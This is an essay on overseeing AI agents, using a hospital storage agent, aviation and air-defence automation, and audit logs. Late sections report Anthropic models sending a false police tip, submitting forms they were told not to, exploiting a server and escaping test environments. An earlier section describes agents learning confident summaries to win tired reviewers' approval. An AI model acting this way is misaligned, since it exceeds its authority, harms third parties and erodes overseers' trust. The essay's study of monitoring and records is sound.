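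The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, mainly because people postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

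The result isn't a clear win for automated review either, since people asked to approve every action apparently blocked slightly more than the automated reviewer did, judging by the figures. But they answered only 18 prompts, and the study can't show how they would have done at the seven-hundredth. The hospital should probably have someone who knows the databases write the rules, and use "ask" only where a person will know something at the time that they don't know in advance.

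### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft has authority over one urgent decision. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, too late for two pilots who died in such crashes that November and December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

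Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project, an open-source effort to build similar software for other aircraft, reports in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* that F-16s equipped with the system have had no crashes of the kind it is meant to prevent in more than eight years.

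One of the people it saved was a student pilot who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The instructor called repeatedly for the student to recover. According to the military news site SOFREP, the system began to pull up when the aircraft was at 8,760 feet and diving at 652 knots. The aircraft recovered fully less than 30 seconds after the loss of control. An approval prompt or a warning would have been useless here. Earlier warning-only systems had failed to solve the problem, partly because an unconscious or disoriented pilot can't respond.

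Auto GCAS acts only under narrow conditions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot and, last, avoid a collision. If the software can't verify its sensor readings, it does nothing, even if that means a crash.

To determine when the system should take over, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The system waits until that limit has passed, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, a manoeuvre familiar to pilots. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the takeover approaches. The pilot can override the system or switch it off. By late 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.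 Lyons and colleagues still worry that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more recklessly.

The designers of auto mode and Auto GCAS both accepted some misses to avoid false alarms, because people switch off a system that keeps interfering. But Auto GCAS has a much easier task. It can measure height and speed and compare them with a map of the terrain, and pilots almost never intend to hit the ground. Auto mode has to work out what someone meant by "clean up". Auto GCAS's record of saves is strong evidence for automating urgent decisions about a measurable danger, but much weaker evidence for automating judgements of consent.

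### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also gave software the authority to move an aircraft's controls, with very different results. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX was meant to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. On a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, false readings from a sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

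Pilots could override MCAS, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that Boeing had communicated the change to them poorly. Boeing usually designs its aircraft to give the pilot final authority, so crews had little reason to expect software that worked against them. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two crashes with a third flight that narrowly avoided crashing, and found that the pilots' responses differed between flights and did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard classifications.

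Boeing relied on pilots to handle the exception, although many didn't know the software existed. F-16 pilots, by contrast, know what Auto GCAS does and can see when it is about to act, so the Boeing case counts more against hidden authority than against automation itself. An authority list should therefore cover automated checks and background software as well as the agent, and the people who may have to override them should see the list and try the override before they need it.

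### Patriot and Aegis

Crews can also miss a system's mistakes even when they know exactly what it does. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors. Their modes are similar, ranging from manual target identification to automatic firing, which a person can only halt. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified and shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

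Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Kahn and colleagues write that doctrine and drills had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the incidents, though, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, faulted the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

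Human confirmation failed here, as advocates of automated checks can fairly say, but the automation had made the original mistake, and the operators who were supposed to catch exceptions had learned not to look for them. Air defence also has no safe default, since holding fire may let a missile through. A check on an AI agent can block actions more safely, because a wrongly blocked deletion usually only has to be attempted again.

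Navy doctrine for Aegis puts more weight on human judgement. Several sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the Aegis crew of the USS Vincennes misidentified an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

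People have to be able to read the underlying data for themselves, quickly and under stress, to know when to doubt a system, as the Patriot operators should have, and when to believe it, as the Vincennes crew should have. A technician who sees only the three questions a day that an automated check passes on will get very little practice at this.

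## The case for keeping people practised in the work they oversee

A person who steps in only when an automated system gets stuck faces the hardest cases with the least practice. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how this happens, mainly with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Those who emphasise practice conclude that approval prompts and automated checks will not protect anyone for long unless overseers still do some of the work themselves.

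### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches the system and takes over when it fails, and both jobs depend on skills operators used to gain by running the plant by hand.

Physical skill fades without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the process swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

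Knowledge fades too. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In the hospital, a technician who once cleared storage by hand might remember that one ward gives its live databases names that look like test copies. A successor who has only answered prompts would have had no chance to learn this.

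Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within a minute can't do that.

Watching a system is a poor substitute for practising the work. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

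Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is unwelcome to a manager who bought the system to save on staff. The paper relies on other people's experiments and doesn't test its whole argument, but each step is plausible and most can be tested separately.

### Situation awareness

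The up-to-date picture is now usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. A technician with good situation awareness sees that a ward wrote to a database four minutes ago, understands that the database is in use, and predicts that nurses will lose their charts if the agent deletes it.

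Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and found that the loss depended heavily on how much control people kept.

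People who do a task themselves have to look up each fact before they can take the next step, and they learn from the result whether they understood it. People who only watch can skip both the lookup and this check on their understanding. Slides from a 2021 National Academies workshop distinguish two ways this goes wrong. Some people stop monitoring the process and miss the failure. Others notice the failure but don't understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

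People are bad at telling when their awareness has slipped. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, since drivers who don't have to steer can look around more but may also stop paying attention. A technician's belief that they are following what is happening is therefore weak evidence that they could take over.

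### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI wears down the critical judgement, knowledge of the field and awareness of what the agent is doing that a person needs to judge the agent's work.

Overseeing an AI agent is harder than overseeing a chemical plant. The overseer usually wants the task finished but also has to check how the agent does it. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and its mistakes can be as fluent as its good work. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. People who use an agent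 in a field new to them may never learn enough to correct it.

The slogan is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and much of the research they cite is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay or performing a colonoscopy, rather than people who approved an agent's actions. Both groups miss practice, so reviewers are likely to lose skill in a similar way, but a reviewer who checks carefully might keep more of it than a writer who hands over the whole essay.

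They also suggest that tired reviewers and the systems they review can form a feedback loop. Suppose that by late afternoon the hospital's technician approves 95 per cent of requests that come with a short, confident summary and 80 per cent of those that mention a doubt, regardless of whether the deletion is safe. If the developer counts approval as success and trains the agent on it, the agent will learn to write confident summaries. Reviewers check these less, so the next round of approvals is even worse evidence of good work. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and approval no longer reflects whether the action was right.

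Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no example of an agent that changed in this way. They support part of it with research showing that language models tend to validate users more often than other people do, and that users prefer and trust the models that do so. Nobody has shown that careless approvals of agents' actions enter training in large enough numbers to matter. A developer could weaken the loop by rewarding independently checked results instead of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. A stronger test would be to train one copy of an agent on alert reviewers' approvals and another on tired reviewers' approvals, then compare them.

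### How to keep people in practice

One option is to divide the task so that a person keeps a real share of it. In the experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Sharing the task was also better than fully manual work, which produced the most tracking errors. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the research on intermediate levels of automation as sparse and its results as mixed. The person's share also has to include some of the thinking, because a technician who only types the deletion command after the agent has chosen the database doesn't practise making that choice.

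With delegation, the person chooses how much of each task to hand over. *What to Automate* (2013) blames many of automation's unexpected harms on designers who fixed its type and level in advance. On a quiet morning, the technician might ask the agent only for a list of databases and decide alone which are unused. When a disk is about to fill, the technician might let the agent choose what to move to slower storage. The authority list would still set the upper limit on what the technician could hand over.

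Letting people choose when to work unaided may not keep them in practice, however. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 finding that operators tended to leave most of the work to the computer when they had little to do, and to override it when they were busy. A hospital would want technicians to practise in quiet periods and get help in busy ones, so it might set a minimum amount of unaided work instead of leaving the choice to them. Everyone also needs to know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment, or two people may each assume that the other, or the computer, is dealing with a problem.

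Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between different tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Moving a technician from one queue of approval prompts to another may relieve boredom, but only doing the work unaided would preserve their skill.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A primitive simulator can teach the basics of how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as set responses. The hospital could give technicians a copy of its storage system without the agent, include a live database with a misleading name, and ask them what they would delete and how they would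 check that it was safe to delete.

Practice has limits when failures unfold within seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, and argued that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an automatic response of this kind.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers about the practice and revealing each planted error afterwards might limit the loss of trust, since they could then distinguish planted errors from the agent's own.

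### Crew resource management

Crews can also practise working together. Aviation's training for this, crew resource management, covers speaking up, cross-checking and sharing out tasks. It grew out of accidents such as the crash of a United Airlines DC-8 near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978, which killed ten people. The aircraft ran out of fuel while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but did not press the point effectively.

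In the hospital, one technician could watch the agent while another took the phone calls, so that somebody always knew the current situation. Before they approved a deletion, the first would read out the database's name and the second, without seeing the agent's explanation, would look up who used it. Even a junior nurse could stop the deletion. The National Academies committee cites studies of military teams in training, in which the most successful teams communicated clearly, helped one another and took on extra tasks when needed.

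Such routines can bring out what someone on the team already knows, but they can't supply missing knowledge. If two technicians have both forgotten how the wards name their databases, neither will catch the other's mistake.

### Adaptation, better tools and better AI

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also point to early reports of mental decline and say that capabilities are advancing faster than people can adjust.

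The distinction between search results and actions is good, but it's an argument, not a measurement. For the early reports, they cite a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post, a doctor's newsletter and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of these can show whether reviewers improve with experience, which would require following the same people for months. Endsley cites a study that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. Decades of experience evidently didn't remove the problem, though flying became much safer over the same period.

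The second objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will give overseers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need the abilities that AI use erodes to assess an explanation, and that explanations can create unwarranted trust. Better interfaces also can't shorten a shift that is too long or ensure that the overseer is qualified.

The evidence on making a system's workings visible is mixed. Endsley cites two large meta-analyses in which it improved situation awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits when automation ran individual components, but failed to replicate them when it took over whole procedural actions. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves like an agent. AI agents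 more closely resemble the second case, so better transparency tools are worth having but may help least with agents, where people most want them.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI becomes better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, that current rules require oversight, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable output over correct output. The rules show only what lawmakers want, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The point about preferences is based on experiments with chatbots. The cheating rates that Gray Swan measured are more direct evidence that today's agents still need checking.

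None of this answers a milder version of the objection. If an agent's error rate fell tenfold, equally skilled reviewers would prevent a tenth as much harm, and a hospital might reasonably spend less on keeping them practised.

### The cost in speed and accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues say least about the drawbacks of their designs. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, but the larger worry is that people are often slower than the machine and sometimes less accurate. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. Anyone who takes work back from a good system loses some of these benefits.

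Advocates of practice can point out that, in the same 18 studies, more automation also went with worse situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But few of the studies involved real operators in realistic work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the fault in that experiment was in the plant, while the automation guiding the operators kept working. This seems a strong reply, since the experiment could hardly show how operators would manage without automation that never failed.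 The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that the strength of the effect in real workplaces is an open question.

Practice is worthwhile for the hospital if it saves more in prevented losses than it costs. Suppose technicians make 100 of the year's storage decisions without the agent, and each takes 20 minutes longer. At €30 an hour, the extra time costs about €1,000. If they also make one more mistake per thousand decisions than the agent would, at €5,000 a mistake, the expected cost rises by €500, to about €1,500 a year. Suppose also that the agent fails badly once in ten years, at a cost of €500,000. If practice raises the chance of preventing that loss by ten percentage points, it saves an average of €5,000 a year, well above its cost. If it raises the chance by only two points, it saves €1,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

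The calculation also depends on where people practise. If each mistake in the unaided work cost €500,000 instead of €5,000, the extra mistakes alone would cost €50,000 a year, ten times the benefit in the favourable case. So technicians should do their unaided work on decisions where mistakes cost little, and rehearse the dangerous ones on a copy of the system, where a bad deletion wastes only an afternoon.

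## The case for organisational responsibility and records of every consequential action

Managers and suppliers, not the hospital's technician, decide how many approval prompts arrive in an afternoon, what the screen shows, how much time there is for practice and where the backups are. Advocates of organisational responsibility therefore want the organisation to prove that its oversight works, which it can't do without records.

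### How a human sign-off can protect a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents. The mildest restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others rely on officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term. All are based on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which Green argues the vast majority of research contradicts. Promising human oversight may therefore do harm, because it makes an agency comfortable with an algorithm that nobody would trust by itself.

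One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and its errors matter if it does.

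The sign-off also affects who takes the blame. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong picture. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

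The Detroit case fits what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the institution behind it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

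Green's case against the sign-off is weaker for AI agents than for risk scores. Much of the evidence concerns people who adjust a statistical prediction, such as a judge who thinks a defendant looks more dangerous than the score suggests. By contrast, an administrator who doubts a deletion can phone the ward to check. Green also concedes that better design might help, for example by making people record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are, because even excellent reviewers would let an agency's leaders say that someone else had checked.

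Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, and show experimentally that people can oversee it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Afterwards the agency would keep collecting data on how staff used it, such as when they overrode it.

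A hospital could adopt most of this without a public vote. Its IT department would explain why the storage agent needs to delete databases, test whether administrators catch bad requests on a copy of the system, and take the results to the hospital's board. It would then have to keep measuring the catch rate, which requires records of the requests people refused or left unanswered as well as those they allowed.

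### What an action record has to hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision from the action record without relying on anyone's memory. Suppose the hospital's administrator allows the deletion of a live database, and the approval screen is badly designed. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213; prompt appeared on 14 October 2026 at 15:42:07 |
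| Request | "Free 2 terabytes by Friday", from the storage manager at 09:10 |
| Information available | The agent had read the name "ward7_test_copy", the size (310 GB) and the time of the last write (15:38). The approval screen showed the name, the size and the agent's label, "unused" |
| Rule applied | Authority list, version 12: the duty administrator must confirm a deletion after calling the ward |
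| Action and parameters | Delete "ward7_test_copy" on server 3; keep no final copy |
| Approval | Duty administrator, staff number 2217, chose "allow" after 4 seconds; no call logged |
| Result | Deletion finished at 15:42:19; Ward 7's medication screens began to fail at 15:42:31 |
| Software | Storage agent 5.1, model build of 30 September, instructions version 31, approval service 2.4 |
| Seal | A code computed from this entry and the seal of entry 48212 |

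If the entry held only the deletion and the staff number, the inquiry would probably stop at the administrator. The full entry also shows that someone had written to the database four minutes earlier. The agent had read this, but the screen left it out. The approval service then accepted a "yes" without the call that the authority list required. The administrator did break a rule, because the approval took four seconds, which is too short to phone a ward. But if the month's other approvals were just as quick, managers could have known for weeks that nobody was phoning the wards.

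The exact parameters matter because a small setting can determine how bad a mistake is. Here, "keep no final copy" made the deletion permanent. The original request lets an investigator compare what the manager asked for with what the agent did. The software versions matter because a supplier can update a model overnight. Even the same version may produce a different answer on a second run, so the hospital can't count on repeating the event and has to keep the original inputs and outputs.

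The system should write most of the entry before the action runs and add the result afterwards. Otherwise a crash halfway through a deletion could leave no trace of its cause. If the system can't write to the record, a deletion should wait. An urgent action, such as pausing a job that is about to fill the disk, should go ahead, and the system can write the entry once the record is available again.

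How much to record also depends on what the agent may do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes that an organisation set audit requirements, permitted tools, checks and ways to undo changes for each level of autonomy. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change a system's configuration, so records are most needed for agents that make changes.

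The PocketOS agent's "confession" was no substitute for such a record. A language model asked why it deleted a database generates a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, and that explanation may not match what caused the deletion. Anthropic has cautioned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its explanations alone, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, labelled as the agent's own account, because it shows what the approver read.

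People's accounts have a similar weakness. In a flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. An honest administrator might likewise recall checking the time of the last write on a screen that never displayed it.

### Protecting the record

The agent's credentials should let it add entries to the record but not change or delete them. The record should also be on separate storage that a different administrator controls. At PocketOS, an action record kept on the same volume as the data could have disappeared with the backups.

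A chain of seals makes tampering visible. The system computes each seal with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes:

seal of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, seal of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits entry 48213 to show a four-minute review instead of a four-second one, its seal no longer matches. Recomputing that seal breaks the next one, and so on to the end of the record. An insider who controlled the whole record could recompute every seal, so the hospital should send the latest one to an outside auditor each night. The insider could then rewrite only the entries made since the last seal was sent without the auditor noticing.

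The chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. To find one, the hospital has to compare the record with an independent source. If the database server counted 14 deletions last month and the action record holds 13, someone should look for the missing one.

How long the hospital should keep records depends on how long mistakes take to surface. Staff notice a failed medication screen within seconds, but they might not notice a wrongly deleted archive until a patient returns the following year. Keeping everything indefinitely would build up patient data and make the records more attractive to thieves. The hospital could keep the parameters, approvals and seals for several years and delete any copied patient details after a few months, unless someone still needs them for an open inquiry. It would have to store those details separately and seal only their hash, so that deleting them didn't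 break the chain.

Investigators and auditors need access to the full entries. Staff should be able to see the entries about themselves, if only to correct mistakes about what they did. The system should also log who reads the entries, since a curious colleague could otherwise browse them for patients' names unnoticed.

### Flight recorders and the AI Act

Airliners have carried such records for decades. Investigators could time the conflicting instructions at Überlingen to the second because both aircraft had recorders. Rules for flight data recorders specify which measurements to store and how often, and large modern aircraft must store dozens of them and keep at least the last 25 hours of data. The memory unit must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

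Records of an emergency can be lost when retention is too short. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running on the ground and overwrote the audio of the emergency, because it held only two hours of sound. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders for airliners later that year.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what each entry should contain. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. None of these articles prescribes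 a method of tamper protection. The duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The hospital's storage agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since it manages disks and doesn't make decisions about patients.

Article 12 is more precise about remote biometric identification, which includes some police uses of facial recognition. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. In a case like Detroit's, that would help an investigator find out whether anyone had checked the match. But critics of the human sign-off might point out that the log must identify only the people who verified the match. Whoever bought the system or decided how close a match had to be would appear, if at all, in other documents.

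Airlines also review their records when nothing has gone wrong. International standards require airlines with large aircraft to analyse data from routine flights for events such as steep approaches or late braking. An airline can then change its training before the habit causes an accident. Article 26 requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems in use, but it does not specify how many log entries someone must read, or how soon.

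### Recording an action and reading the record

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect.

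The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip, but found it in the website's records once Anthropic told them. Two organisations had therefore stored evidence of the action for more than two months before either recognised it.

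The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy became unavailable. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the government agencies involved.

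Stored transcripts made it possible to trace the tip partly to a gap in the model's instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of those instructions, which forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive" but did not forbid sending forms. Whoever wrote them had apparently not considered a police tip line. Transcripts are much better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content, with no sign of an attempt to deceive, but added that further analysis might change its view.

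Anthropic found the tip during a review that it had started for another reason. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic later widened it to tests that used real websites. The earliest of the cybersecurity incidents dated from April, so evidence had been available for about three months when Anthropic began reading those transcripts on 23 July. It halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day because of what it found.

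But people can't read every record. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the later search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. Reading that many transcripts at half a minute each would take about four million hours, or a year's work for more than 2,000 people. Programs have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious entries to people.

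Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If the hospital's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, five of them harmful, a reviewer who reads a random 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. The hospital should therefore have someone read every entry for a consequential action, preferably by the next day, and search the rest automatically for things like messages sent outside the hospital. A search for forms sent to government websites might well have found the Philadelphia tip on the first night. But someone would have had to think of that search in advance, so a small random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody anticipated.

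Anthropic has since added an automated check that runs before the AI acts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The check looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over stored transcripts and found errors in how it had set up some of its test environments. After the October findings, it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could be confident in its safeguards.

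Outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company reads its records unless it has to report what it finds. On the day Anthropic published its October report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. However, a deadline that runs from discovery never begins for a company that doesn't read its records. Regulators could also ask how soon after each action the company reviewed it.

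### Whether expecting a review makes people careful

A record might also prevent mistakes if people check more carefully when they know someone will read it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with 181 non-pilots. An automated aid sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Participants held accountable for overall performance or accurate decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed did not help.

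The result for speed matters to anyone who designs the reviews. The hospital records how long each approval took, and a manager could easily use those times to rank technicians by requests handled per hour. That would wrongly make technicians accountable for speed. The manager could instead use the times to find approvals that were too quick for anyone to have read the request.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier and colleagues made some of them more accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

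One plausible explanation is that pilots already expect others to examine their work, so an experimenter's instructions add little. The study also had only about 25 pilots, so it could have missed a modest effect. The finding about felt accountability came from a post hoc analysis and may not show cause and effect. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case telling other pilots to feel responsible would achieve little.

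Announcing that someone will review approvals takes the hospital little effort and might help new technicians, who are more like the people in the first experiment. The hospital should not expect much improvement from experienced staff. Neither experiment tested what happens after months of routine work, when people have learned whether anyone reads the entries.

### Surveillance, blame and defensive working

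A record that times every click also lets managers watch employees. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use it to set quotas or to build a case against someone they already want to dismiss. It could even worsen the moral crumple zone, since it is easier to show a disciplinary panel the administrator's four seconds than the months in which managers left a bad screen in place.

People who expect blame may protect themselves without making patients safer. A technician might refuse every unfamiliar request, or pass all of them to a manager who knows less about databases. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats agreeing with the algorithm too often as a sign that the reviewer isn't really deciding. A technician who knew this could refuse a few harmless requests each week to look attentive. This is another reason to count wrong refusals as well as missed errors.

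Aviation has a partial answer in no-blame reporting. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. EU law takes a similar approach, often called "just culture", which protects staff who make honest mistakes in line with their training, but not those who are grossly negligent or wilfully break rules.

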